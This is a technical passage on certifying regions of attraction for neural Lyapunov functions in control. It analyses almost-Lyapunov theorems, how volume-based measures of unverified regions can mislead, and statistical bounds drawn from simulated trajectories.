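In the two examples that Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested, all counterexamples lay on the border of the estimate, where removing them shrinks the estimate only slightly. Both systems have two variables, so the 50-by-50 grid gives at most 2,500 cubes. At the same resolution, a system with six variables would have up to 15.6 billion.

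### How a small pocket captures a long tube

We constructed the following example to show what can go wrong if we keep the states above a pocket, even a tiny one.

Start with the inward flow x1' = −x1, x2' = −x2, for which V = x1² + x2² decreases everywhere except at the origin. Then change the first equation near the point p = (0.5, 0):

x1' = −x1(1 − 2β), x2' = −x2, with β = max(0, 1 − |x − p|/0.01).

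The change affects only a disc of radius 0.01 around p. Within 0.005 of p, β is above ½, so x1 grows instead of shrinking. The pocket is this smaller disc, except for a sliver at its edge.

No trajectory leaves the smaller disc, because on its edge β = ½ and the velocity is (0, −x2), which points towards the horizontal axis. Inside, x1 grows and x2 decays. Every trajectory in the disc therefore converges to the stable point (0.505, 0), except the one that rests at (0.495, 0).

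Trajectories that start further out move straight towards the origin until they meet the larger disc. If a trajectory starts with x1 ≥ 0.51 and |x2| ≤ 0.0098·x1, then x1 is at most 0.51 when it meets the disc, so |x2| is at most 0.0098 × 0.51 ≈ 0.005. The trajectory cannot get past x1 = 0.5 without entering the pocket, so it ends at (0.505, 0).

The captured states form a thin wedge that reaches from the pocket to the edge of the unit disc, where it is about 0.02 wide. Its area is about ½ × 0.0196 × (1 − 0.51²) = 0.00725, which is 92 times the area of the pocket. V decreases at every state in the wedge, so a search for violations finds none there.

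Shrinking the pocket increases this ratio. Halving the pocket's radius divides its area by four but only halves the area of the wedge. In n dimensions, the pocket's volume scales with the n-th power of its radius, and the tube's volume with the (n − 1)-th power. The same construction in six dimensions gives a ratio of about 970.

### Almost Lyapunov functions

The pocket in this example is dangerous because it contains an equilibrium. If trajectories keep moving through a small pocket, V may not have time to rise much before they leave. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove a theorem based on this idea. They choose a rate a > 0 and count a state as failing if dV/dt ≥ −aV, so their pockets also include states where V falls too slowly. The theorem has four assumptions:

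- The band c1 ≤ V ≤ c2 is compact, and both f and the slope ∇V change by a bounded amount per unit of distance.
- The band contains no equilibrium, so f(x) ≠ 0 throughout it.
- The largest value of dV/dt in the band, b, is less than a·c1.
- Each connected pocket has volume at most ε, where ε is below a threshold ε̄ that depends on the system and on V.

The conclusion involves a margin

m = h·ε^(1/n) + g·ε,

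where n is the number of state variables and h and g are constants. If a trajectory starts in the band with V < c2 − m, V never exceeds c2, and after a finite time it stays at or below c1 + m. The number of pockets doesn't matter, because the volume limit applies to each one separately.

The first term of the margin, h·ε^(1/n), equals M1 times the radius of a ball of volume ε, where M1 is the steepest slope of V in the band. The second term limits how far V can rise temporarily.

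The assumption about equilibria is essential because a trajectory that starts at an equilibrium never moves. An earlier theorem, which Liu and colleagues restate in an appendix, omits this assumption and relies on volume alone. Its threshold is so small that they could not construct an example in which the theorem applies and V rises anywhere.

### The tube argument

The proof shows that a trajectory along which V rises needs room around it, and that a small pocket soon runs out of room.

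1. The derivative dV/dt changes by at most some amount α per unit of distance. If V is rising at a state, then dV/dt is still above −aV at all nearby states, so a ball around the state lies inside the pocket. The proof applies this to every state where V falls more slowly than ηaV, for a chosen η between 0 and 1. The radius of the ball is then γ = (1 − η)a·c1/(α + ηa·M1).
2. As the trajectory moves, a disc of radius γ perpendicular to its path sweeps out a tube inside the pocket. The tube's volume is the disc's area (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) times the length of the path.
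3. The tube's volume cannot exceed ε, which limits the length of the path. The speed in the band has a positive minimum, so this also limits the time that the trajectory spends there.
4. V is falling at a rate of at least ηa·c1 when the trajectory enters and leaves this part of the pocket, and dV/dt needs time to change from negative to positive and back. If the visit is short enough, V loses more than it gains.

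Step 2 fails if the tube overlaps itself, since a trajectory could then circle in one place without covering new volume. The minimum speed rules this out too. If the velocity changes by at most L1 per unit of distance, a trajectory moving at speed s or more cannot turn in a circle of radius less than s/L1, so short tubes don't overlap themselves.

The first and last visits need separate treatment because a trajectory may start or end inside a pocket. V can increase over these visits, by at most g·ε in total.

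### The authors' example

Liu and colleagues test the theorem on a spiral:

x1' = −λx1 + 2x2, x2' = −2x1 − λx2.

Here λ = 1 except in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0), where it falls linearly to −0.01 at the centre. With V = x1² + x2², dV/dt = −2λV, so V rises near the centre of the disc at a rate of up to 0.0128. The band runs from V = 0.49 to V = 1, and with a = 2, the pocket is the whole disc.

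The speed in the band is at least 1.4, and b = 0.0128 is far below a·c1 = 0.98. With η = 0.6, the tube's radius is 0.0021 and the threshold ε̄ is 0.000386. The disc's area is 0.000314, which is below the threshold, so the theorem applies.

The paper gives h = 0.0042 and uses it directly as the first part of the margin, but the formula in the proof gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for that part. Adding g·ε, about 0.0007, brings the margin to 0.0207. Trajectories that start in the band with V below about 0.979 therefore end with V at or below about 0.511, which is slightly weaker than the printed result.

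The disc only narrowly passes the test, even though V hardly rises in it. If λ were −0.1 at the centre, V would rise ten times as fast there, and the threshold would drop to about 0.00005, well below the disc's area. Trajectories would still converge, because they cross the disc in about a hundredth of a unit of time. Liu and colleagues describe their threshold as rather conservative and attribute this to the tube's radius, which is only a fifth of the disc's.

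### The n-th root in 2, 6 and 12 dimensions

The margin depends strongly on dimension when we know only a pocket's volume. The table gives the margin's first term, without g·ε, for a volume of one millionth, with V = |x|² and c2 = 1, so M1 = 2.

| State variables | ε^(1/n) | Radius of a ball of volume ε | First term of the margin | Starts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00056 | 0.0011 | V < 0.999 |
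| 6 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.152 | V < 0.848 |
| 12 | 0.316 | 0.309 | 0.617 | V < 0.383 |

In twelve dimensions the result is useless, because the theorem requires a trajectory to start below 0.383 and guarantees only that it ends below c1 + 0.617.

The margin is much better when we know that a pocket is small in every direction, because the n-th root converts volume back into width. A leftover cube of width 0.01 has volume 0.01ⁿ, whose n-th root is 0.01 in any dimension. The first term of the margin is then 0.011 in two dimensions and only 0.020 in twelve.

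The threshold ε̄ also falls quickly as the dimension n grows, because it contains γⁿ⁻¹. With the constants from the spiral example, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in six dimensions, the volume of a six-dimensional cube 0.005 wide. Undecided boxes that touch count as one pocket, so even a short row of cubes this size would exceed the threshold.

### Obtaining the constants for a neural V

The theorem requires bounds on the slope of V and on how quickly that slope changes, the smallest and largest speeds in the band, a bound on how quickly f changes, and b. The smooth networks of Li and colleagues qualify, but the ReLU-based functions of Ledesma Martin and Pauli do not because they have creases.

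A verifier can compute most of the constants for these networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how the tool adds the derivatives of a network or closed loop to its computation graph and bounds them like any other output. This gives proven bounds on the slope of V and on the rate of change of f. Bounding the change in the slope requires second derivatives, whose bounds are likely to be looser.

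To obtain a minimum speed, the verifier only has to show that f is nonzero inside the pockets. Outside them, dV/dt is below −aV and |dV/dt| is at most M1 times the speed, so the speed is at least a·c1/M1.

The harder problem is that the constants may be too large to be useful. For their pendulum with a neural controller, Hsieh and colleagues report a bound on the order of 10⁴ for the rate of change of f, compared with 10 to 100 for their other systems with transcendental functions. Raising this constant from about 91 to 10⁴ in the spiral example would lower the threshold from 0.000386 to about 0.00000003, the area of a square less than 0.0002 wide.

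In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) applied the theorem to neural functions without calculating these constants. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning, estimated dV/dt from consecutive states, and marked the failing cells on plots. For the pendulum, they found only a few scattered failing cells inside a sublevel set and concluded that the conditions held. They reached the same conclusion for a car and a twelve-variable quadrotor.

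Without a value for ε̄, the plots cannot show that the pockets are small enough. Chang and Gao's version of the theorem also omits the assumption about equilibria, and the captured-wedge example would also produce a few scattered failing cells. The plots are useful evidence about V, but they don't certify a region of attraction.

For a neural V with two or three state variables and a gentle controller, we could probably calculate all the constants and apply the theorem. In six or more dimensions, the threshold is likely to be so small that a verifier that can shrink every undecided region below it could usually complete the ordinary proof instead.

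### Checking one pocket directly

Analyzing each pocket separately can give a much better result than using constants for the whole band. In the spiral example, x2' is at most −2 × 0.79 + 0.01 = −1.57 inside the disc. A trajectory therefore crosses the disc's height of 0.02 in at most 0.0127 units of time, and V rises by at most 0.0128 × 0.0127, or about 0.00016.

The trajectory also cannot return to the disc immediately. x2 keeps falling throughout the square that extends 0.1 from the disc's centre in each direction, so the trajectory must leave the square before it can enter the disc again. Leaving takes at least 0.04 units of time, because the trajectory must travel at least 0.09 at a speed of at most 2.24. Within the band, V falls by at least 0.98 × 0.04, or about 0.039, in that time. This is more than 200 times the largest possible rise, so every trajectory starting in the band with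 V below 0.9998 reaches V = 0.49.

This argument needs only bounds on f and dV/dt over one small square, and a verifier can compute those bounds for a neural V too. It works when the flow crosses the pocket in a clear direction. It correctly fails for the pocket around (0.5, 0), where the velocity is zero at two points.

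## Measuring the unverified region by volume

Li and colleagues accept an unverified hole around the equilibrium, V ≤ c1, because it is small. They measure its size as a fraction of the volume of the whole region, V ≤ c2. Neither volume has a formula when V is learned, so they estimate both from random samples. This works well in two dimensions, but in six dimensions, 50 million samples can miss a hole nearly a fifth as wide as the whole region.

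### Estimating a volume from random samples

The Monte Carlo method needs a box of known volume B that contains the set. Draw N points uniformly in the box and count the K points, or hits, that land in the set. The estimate is

volume ≈ B·K/N.

If the set fills a fraction p of the box, the hit count K has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). For small p, the standard deviation is close to √K, so the relative error is about 1/√K. A hundred hits give an error of about 10% and ten thousand give about 1%, regardless of how many samples were needed.

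In high dimensions, very few samples land in small sets. For example, if V = |x|² in the box from −1 to 1 on every axis, the hole V ≤ 0.01 is a tenth as wide as the region V ≤ 1, whatever the number of dimensions.

| State variables | Region's share of the box | Hole's share of the region | Expected hits in the hole from 50 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1 in 100 | 393,000 |
| 6 | 8.1% | 1 in a million | 4 |
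| 12 | 0.033% | 1 in 10¹² | 0.00000002 |

In twelve dimensions, a single hit would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples on average. Large sets present the same difficulty if they fill little of their box. *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) shows this with a cube in up to 64 dimensions, where 100,000 samples give an estimate far from the known volume.

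Some authors count grid points instead. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, multiplies the share of grid points inside the certified set by the volume of the box. This is reasonable for a large set but unsuitable for a small hole. Fifty million grid points in six dimensions is only about 19 per axis. The middle point of such a grid is the equilibrium, so the hole contains one grid point whether it is a millimetre wide or a tenth as wide as the box. Random sampling avoids this problem and also provides an error estimate.

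### The reported holes

For each of ten systems, Li and colleagues list one example of c1 and c2, the volume of the hole, and the hole's share of the region. The table shows the seven systems where at least one sample landed in the hole. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

| System | State variables | Volume of the hole | Share of the region | Hits, approximately | Width of the hole relative to the region |
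|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.038 | 0.014% | 1,800 | 1.2% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.015 | 0.025% | 3,700 | 1.6% |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 0.17 | 0.016% | 1,100 | 1.3% |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 0.36 | 0.012% | 1,250 | 1.1% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 0.057 | 0.08% | 10,300 | 2.8% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 0.040 | 0.03% | 3,500 | 1.7% |
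| Cartpole | 4 | 0.0154 | 0.003% | 16 | 7.4% |

The hit counts assume that Li and colleagues drew all the samples uniformly from the final training boxes, whose sizes they publish. For the cartpole, the calculation is:

1. The box extends to ±4.8, ±3.6, ±13.2 and ±13.2, so its volume is 9.6 × 7.2 × 26.4 × 26.4 ≈ 48,174.
2. Each of the 50 million samples represents a volume of 48,174/50,000,000 ≈ 0.000963.
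3. The reported volume of 0.0154 therefore corresponds to 0.0154/0.000963 ≈ 15.98, or 16 hits.

The result is close to a whole number. A result this close would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it is mild evidence for the assumption.

For the two-variable systems, the sampling error is between 1% and 3%, small enough to ignore. The box for the Van der Pol oscillator is slightly uncertain because the published size is ±6 by ±8.5, but the example commands in Li and colleagues' released code use ±6 by ±9.6. With the larger box, the count would be about 3,300 instead of 3,700, which hardly changes the error.

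Sixteen hits give a much less precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from 9.1 to 26.0, which corresponds to a volume of 0.0088 to 0.025 for the cartpole's hole.

The cartpole's share is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If the hole's volume of 0.0154 is 0.003% of the region's, the region has a volume of about 513, or at least 440 allowing for rounding. But the mean volume over five training runs was 306, with a standard deviation of 54. The example may come from a run with an unusually large region, or the share may be wrong. The hole would be 0.005% of a region of mean volume.

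### From volume to width

Suppose the hole is a scaled-down copy of the region, s times as wide in every direction. In n dimensions its volume is then sⁿ times the region's. A volume share p therefore corresponds to a width share of

s = p^(1/n).

Li and colleagues describe all their holes as less than 0.1% of the region. That share of the volume corresponds to about 3% of the width in two dimensions, 32% in six, and 56% in twelve. So a twelve-dimensional hole can be more than half as wide as the region and still look negligible by volume. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional set lies near its boundary. For example, half the volume of a twelve-dimensional ball is in the outer 6% of its radius.

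The rule changes how the seven measured holes compare. The cartpole's hole has the smallest share by volume but is the widest relative to its region. Its relative width is 7.4%, more than two and a half times that of the next widest, which belongs to path tracking with small torque. Using the mean region instead of the published share raises the cartpole's figure to 8.4%.

Widths also have physical units, so an engineer can judge them. If the cartpole's hole had the proportions of the training box, it would be 2.4% as wide as the box on every axis. The cart could then be up to 11 cm from its target and the pole up to about 5 degrees from upright, with speeds of up to about 0.3 m/s and 0.3 rad/s. Whether that is small enough depends on the task, and an engineer couldn't tell from a volume of 0.0154.

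The real hole may not have the same shape as the region or the box. The n-th root gives a kind of average width, but a long, thin hole can extend much further than that in one direction.

### Zero hits in six dimensions

Li and colleagues report a volume of 0 and a share of 0% for the three six-variable systems, because none of the samples landed in the hole. These systems are the planar quadrotor, a planar vertical take-off and landing aircraft (PVTOL), and a ducted fan, which flies on the thrust of an enclosed propeller.

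No hits in N independent samples is compatible with a share of up to about 3/N of the box at 95% confidence, a bound that the next section derives. For the planar quadrotor:

1. The box has sides of 24, 26.4, 24, 38.4, 40.8 and 177.6, so its volume is about 4.23 billion.
2. Each sample represents a volume of 4.23 billion/50 million ≈ 84.6.
3. The hole could therefore have a volume of up to about 3 × 84.6 ≈ 254.
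4. The mean region has a volume of 6.64 million, so 254 is about 0.004% of it.
5. The sixth root of this share is about 0.18, so a hole of the same shape as the region could be 18% as wide.

| System | Volume of the box | Largest hole compatible with zero hits | Share of the mean region | Width relative to the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar quadrotor | 4.23 billion | 254 | 0.0038% | 18% |
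| PVTOL | 5.06 million | 0.30 | 0.0016% | 16% |
| Ducted fan | 13.0 million | 0.78 | 0.0018% | 16% |

These calculations combine single examples of the boxes and levels, which may not come from the same run, with region volumes averaged over five runs. The volume of the quadrotor's region had a standard deviation of 70% of the mean, but the width depends on the sixth root of the volume, so it varies much less. The width is 18% at the mean volume, 22% at one standard deviation below it, and 17% at one standard deviation above.

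A volume of 254 is large compared with earlier results on this system. When Li and colleagues trained controllers with Shi and colleagues' method, the certified regions had an average volume of 44.5. At one sample per 84.6 units of volume, a region of that size would contain about half a sample on average, and there is about a 59% chance that all 50 million samples would miss it.

A hole of volume 254 with the same proportions as the box would extend 0.75 m to either side of the target and 0.83 m above and below it, and would include tilts of up to 43 degrees and rotation at up to 5.6 rad/s. A less regular hole could extend further in one direction. For example, a hole 13% as wide as the region along five axes could span the whole region along the sixth without exceeding that volume.

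The true holes may be much smaller than these limits. The PVTOL's c1 is 0.003 and the ducted fan's is 0.0058, so their holes may well be tiny. The quadrotor's c1 is 0.096, about nine times the typical value for the two-variable systems, so there is more reason to examine its hole. But levels from different networks aren't directly comparable, because a hole's size depends on the shape of V as well as the level.

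Calling these sets the unverified region is also misleading, because the levels for the six-variable systems are supported only by a gradient search, not a proof. Almost all of each region therefore remains formally unproved, not just the hole.

### Comparing regions between methods

Researchers also use volume to compare their certified regions with earlier ones, and the n-th root matters just as much in these comparisons. The table compares the mean regions that Li and colleagues report for their own method with those for the best earlier method they tested. The baseline is Yang and colleagues' method for path tracking and Shi and colleagues' method for the other four comparisons. The box volumes come from the original papers, on the assumption that Li and colleagues kept the same boxes when they tested these methods.

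| System | State variables | Earlier region | Volume of its box | Li and colleagues' region | Gain in volume | Gain per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 24.1 | 36 | 122 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 487.5 | 576 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 49.9 | 5,429 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 0.927 | 16 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 5,429 | 6,640,000 | 149,000 | 7.3 |

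The gain for the PVTOL is more than sixty times the gain for the pendulum by volume, but the two are nearly equal per axis. The quadrotor's 150,000-fold gain in volume corresponds to a region about seven times as wide, which is substantial and still the largest improvement in the table. Compared with Yang and colleagues' quadrotor region, which has a volume of 2.33, the gain is about 2.8 million-fold by volume and twelvefold per axis.

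Li and colleagues give the range of gains as 5 to 150,000 in their abstract, but their results also include smaller gains. For the double integrator, the mean volume of the region grew from 130.3 to 302.5, a factor of 2.3, or 1.5 per axis.

The boxes explain part of these gains. Shi and colleagues' pendulum region already filled 85% of its box, so almost any further gain required a larger box. For the quadrotor, certifying the entire original box would have increased the volume 122-fold, but Li and colleagues' region is about 1,200 times as large as that box. Their method's ability to expand the box during training is a real advantage, but the comparison doesn't show how the earlier methods would perform with larger boxes. Li and colleagues make the same point about the double integrator, where the initial box clearly limits the baseline.

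The box for the quadrotor also grew unevenly. Compared with Shi and colleagues' box, its position range is 16 to 18 times as wide, its angular velocity range is 30 times as wide, and its tilt range is only about four times as wide. The tilt range covers nearly four full turns, so the volume can count the same physical orientation several times. An average gain per axis shows neither the uneven growth nor the repeated counting.

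The standard of evidence also differs, because Shi and colleagues formally verified their published quadrotor controller, whereas the new region passed only a gradient search. The new method finds a candidate region about seven times as wide.

The certified sets for quadrotors with incomplete measurements show how misleading raw volumes can be. The controller receives only lidar distances and must estimate the state, which raises the number of variables to eight. The whole box has a volume of only about 0.001. Yang and colleagues' certified set has a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, and Shi and colleagues' has a volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If the box were shrunk equally along every axis to the volume of the larger set, it would still be 43% as wide. The 164-fold gain in volume between the two sets amounts to a factor of 1.9 along each axis.

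Volumes also depend on the units. Measuring the planar quadrotor's tilt and angular velocity in degrees instead of radians multiplies every volume by 57.3², or about 3,300. Shares and gains stay the same, so they are the only volume figures readers can compare without checking the units.

### Sampling the hole more precisely

The simplest improvement is to sample a smaller box around the equilibrium. Making the planar quadrotor's box a fifth as wide on every axis would reduce its volume by a factor of 15,625. Fifty million samples with no hits would then limit the hole to a volume of about 0.016 and a width of 3.7% of the region's width. Getting the same result in the original box would take 15,625 times as many samples.

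This works only if the smaller box contains the whole hole. A verifier can confirm this by proving that V > c1 everywhere in the original box outside the smaller one. This inequality should be much easier to prove than the decrease condition, because it involves neither the dynamics nor the derivatives of V. The proof also rules out a second piece of the set V ≤ c1 elsewhere in the original box.

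A small hole may not need sampling at all. Near its minimum, a smooth V is approximately quadratic, so the hole is approximately an ellipsoid. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of V at the minimum, and let e = c1 − V_min be the height of c1 above the minimum. If H is positive definite, the volume is approximately

ωₙ(2e)^(n/2)/√(det H),

where ωₙ = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) is the volume of the unit ball, about 3.14 in two dimensions, 5.17 in six and 1.34 in twelve. Computing H takes a fraction of a second even for a twelve-variable system.

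The formula uses e, not c1. According to the notes to their released code, Li and colleagues typically set the inner level c1 to around V(0) + 0.001, so e may be only about 0.001 even if c1 is 0.01. Using 0.01 for e would then overestimate the volume by a factor of 10 in two dimensions and 1,000 in six.

For example, let V = 0.009 + x1² + 100x2² and c1 = 0.01. The Hessian has 2 and 200 on its diagonal, so √(det H) = 20, and the area is π × 0.002/20 ≈ 0.00031. The formula is exact here because V is quadratic. For a learned V, the approximation becomes less reliable as the hole grows, so it could be less accurate for the quadrotor, which has a high c1. A quick test is to evaluate V at the ends of the ellipsoid's axes, where it should be close to c1.

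### A chain of nested sets

When the hole is too large for the quadratic approximation and too small for direct sampling, a chain of sublevel sets can give its volume. The levels run from c2 to c1, spaced so that each set has about half the volume of the previous one. Sampling each set gives the share of its points that fall in the next. The hole's volume is the region's volume multiplied by all these shares.

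Suppose the quadrotor's hole has the largest volume compatible with zero hits, 0.0038% of the region, or about 1 part in 26,000. Fifteen halvings are enough to reach it, since 2¹⁵ is about 33,000. With 10,000 independent samples per step, each share has a relative error of 1%, and the combined error is √15 × 1%, or about 3.9%. The chain uses 150,000 samples, while direct sampling of the box would need about 11 billion for the same precision.

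Physicists use the same idea to measure the volume of all configurations with energy below a given value. In standard nested sampling, each round discards a fixed fraction of the samples, those with the highest energy, so the expected reduction in volume is fixed and the energy levels are random. *A Partition Function Estimator* (2024) uses a variant in which the random error is in the volumes instead of the energy levels. For a Lyapunov function, V replaces the energy.

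Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, work in the opposite direction, starting from a ball of known volume inside the set. They run random walks biased towards or away from the centre, and use the overlap between these walks to calculate how much larger the whole set is than the ball. They applied the method to packings of 32 soft spheres, whose basins have 93 dimensions. For disordered packings, most of a basin's volume lay at distances from the centre where only about one direction in 10³⁰ was still inside the basin, so direct sampling would never have found those states.

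The difficult step in all these methods is drawing uniform samples from a set with no simple formula. A random walk can do this, but successive points are correlated, and a walk that starts in one piece of a disconnected set may never reach the others. Li and colleagues use gradient steps to find training points inside a sublevel set, but these points aren't uniformly distributed, because each one stops moving as soon as it enters the set and many end up close to the edge.

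Volume estimates have stronger guarantees for convex sets. *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (2018) describes the algorithm of Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, which intersects the set with a sequence of growing balls. In n dimensions, each ball's radius is 2^(1/n) times the previous one, so the volume of the intersection at most doubles at each step. The number of membership tests in a later algorithm grows roughly as n⁴/ε² for a relative error of ε, which is manageable in twelve dimensions. *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) reduces the number of steps by choosing the sequence adaptively.

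These guarantees don't apply to most learned Lyapunov functions, whose sublevel sets can have any shape. They do apply to the convex networks that Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested, because every sublevel set of a convex function is convex.

### Adding up the undecided boxes

A verifier can also give an upper bound on the unverified volume without sampling error. If Li and colleagues' algorithm runs out of time, the total volume of the boxes still undecided is an upper bound on the volume of the part of the band where the decrease condition is unproved. Adding the volume of the hole V ≤ c1 gives an upper bound for the whole unverified region.

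After 40 splits, a box has 1/2⁴⁰ of the original volume. The quadrotor's domain has a volume of 4.23 billion, so 10,000 such boxes have a total volume of about 38. Forty splits across six axes halve each axis between six and seven times on average, so each box is about 1% as wide as the domain. The list also records where the boxes are, which shows whether they surround the equilibrium or form pockets elsewhere.

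Measuring the unverified region requires adding the volumes of the undecided boxes, because boxes differ in size. At the end of training for the planar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues had 29 million boxes, and 95.6% of them passed without further splitting. The remaining 4.4%, about 1.3 million boxes, don't necessarily fill 4.4% of the domain. Difficult areas are split more often, so these boxes are probably smaller than average. α,β-CROWN later verified all the undecided boxes, which required examining 154 million boxes.

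### Reporting widths along each axis

The most useful description of a hole is its extent along each state variable. For variable i, this is the largest |xᵢ| among the states with V ≤ c1. Under the quadratic approximation, and measured from the minimum of V, it equals

√(2e·(H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ),

where (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. In the example with V = 0.009 + x1² + 100x2², the hole extends to ±0.032 in x1 and ±0.0032 in x2. A verifier can turn such estimates into guaranteed limits by proving that V > c1 wherever |xᵢ| exceeds a chosen value.

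When the unverified region is tilted relative to the axes, its principal directions add useful information. Martiniani and colleagues find these directions by running a random walk inside a basin and measuring how far the walk spreads in each direction. They combine the spreads into an asphericity factor, which is 0 when the spreads are all equal and 1 when the walk extends in only one direction.

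Some papers describe part of their result by width. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the equilibrium, so its radius gives the extent in every direction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report both how far their verified box extends along each axis and the area of the certified set inside it. For the pendulum, the box reached 28.2 on average with the PLNet and 27.2 with the quadratic V, but the certified set filled about 26% of the box with the PLNet and only about 11% with the quadratic V. The box widths alone don't show this difference, so a paper should give the certified set's widths as well as its area.

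## What simulated trajectories show

The most direct test of a claimed region of attraction is to simulate the closed loop from starting states inside the set and count the runs that don't reach the target. Li and colleagues use this test to filter every controller before they try the gradient search and the formal verifier. When they weakened their training method, either by choosing the training states at random or by skipping the first training stage, none of the resulting controllers for the cartpole or the planar quadrotor passed the simulation test.

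*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) studies the same procedure in physics. Basin stability is the probability that a system returns to a given attractor after a random disturbance.

### From zero failures to a bound

Suppose that a share p of the starting states in the set fail to converge. A random start then converges with probability 1 − p, and N independent starts all converge with probability

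(1 − p)^N.

If 1% of starts fail, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent random starts is about 0.00004. A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence that the failing share is below 1%.

To get a bound at 95% confidence, set (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and solve for p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

For a confidence of 1 − δ, 1/δ replaces 20. A confidence level of 95% means that if the true failing share is above the bound, a test with N starts has at most a 5% chance of producing no failures.

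The table gives the number of runs without a failure that each bound requires.

| Failing share to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes less than five times as many runs, while making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

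If K runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces the zero-failure bound. It is the value of p at which K or fewer failures would have probability δ. When N is large and p is small, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean Np. For one failure at 95% confidence, the equation is

e^(−Np)(1 + Np) = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 4.74/N. Two failures give 6.30/N, and ten give 17.0/N. Ten failures in a million runs are thus compatible with a failing share of up to 0.0017%, compared with the observed 0.001%.

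All these bounds depend on four conditions:

- The starts are independent draws from a stated distribution.
- Nobody adjusts the set after seeing the results, unless the bound allows for it.
- The runs last long enough to tell convergence from failure.
- The simulation is accurate enough to give each start the right label.

### A million trajectories in twelve dimensions

The number of state variables doesn't appear in any of these formulas, because each run gives only a yes-or-no result. Schultz and colleagues make the same point about estimating a basin's volume, since the estimate doesn't depend on the basin's shape. A test with a million starts therefore gives the same bound for a pendulum as for a drone, although each drone run may take longer.

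The test is especially valuable when its starting states follow the distribution the machine will meet in use. Schultz and colleagues choose the distribution to reflect which disturbances are likely. The failing share is then the probability that the controller fails to recover from a random disturbance, and the shape of the failing set doesn't affect that probability.

A uniform distribution over a sublevel set rarely has this meaning, which makes the bound harder to use. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories of a quadrotor with 12 state variables, and all of them converged. If the starts were independent and uniform, the share of the region that fails is at most about 3/1,000,000, or 0.0003%, at 95% confidence. The region has a mean volume of 1.17 billion, so the failing states could occupy a volume of up to about 3,500.

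By the width rule from the previous section, a failing set of the same shape as the region could be

(0.000003)^(1/12) ≈ 0.35

times as wide. Halving this width would take 4,096 times as many trajectories, or about 4 billion. The result is also insensitive to smaller changes in N. With only 200,000 trajectories, the width would be 40% instead of 35%.

The problem is most serious for users who care about one part of the region. Suppose an operator starts the drone only in a central copy of the region that is half as wide in every direction. This copy has 1/4,096 of the volume, so only about 244 of the million starts would have landed in it, and the bound there is 3/244, or about 1.2%. A copy a third as wide would be expected to contain about two starts, too few for a useful bound.

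The bound limits how common initial states that fail to converge can be, but not where they are or how far they extend. It stays above zero no matter how many runs converge.

Simulations have two advantages over checks of the decrease condition. They can detect a small trap more easily than its size suggests, because every trajectory that flows into the trap also fails, even if it starts outside, as in the captured wedge described earlier. They also show what happens inside the hole around the equilibrium. In the earlier example of trajectories that end up circling the origin, a check of the band passes, but simulations would show that the trajectories never settle.

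### Drawing the starting states

Li and colleagues write only that they "randomly sample trajectories from the sublevel set". For the 12-variable system, they don't give the sampling distribution, run length, time step, final box or levels. The instructions for their released code, Verified-Intelligence's *Two-Stage Neural Controller Training*, mention a script for trajectory tests. The example for the Van der Pol oscillator simulates 50,000 steps of 0.001 s (50 s), but the instructions don't explain how the script chooses starting points. The 0.0003% figure therefore depends on an assumption about the sampling that is not confirmed in the paper.

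Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw independent, uniformly distributed states from a sublevel set. It draws states uniformly from a box that contains the set and keeps those with V ≤ c2. The number of draws needed depends on how much of the box the set fills. With the published boxes and mean volumes, about one draw in 157 would land in the cartpole's region, and one in 637 in the planar quadrotor's. The rejected draws add little computation, because rejecting a state takes one evaluation of V, while a simulation can take tens of thousands of steps.

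In twelve dimensions, the number of draws per start varies enormously with the shape of the set. The ball in the previous section fills 0.033% of its box, so each start takes about 3,100 draws. If the set is instead an ellipsoid ten times as long as it is wide, lying along the diagonal of the box, each start takes about 190 million draws even in the tightest possible box, and a million starts take 1.9 × 10¹⁴.

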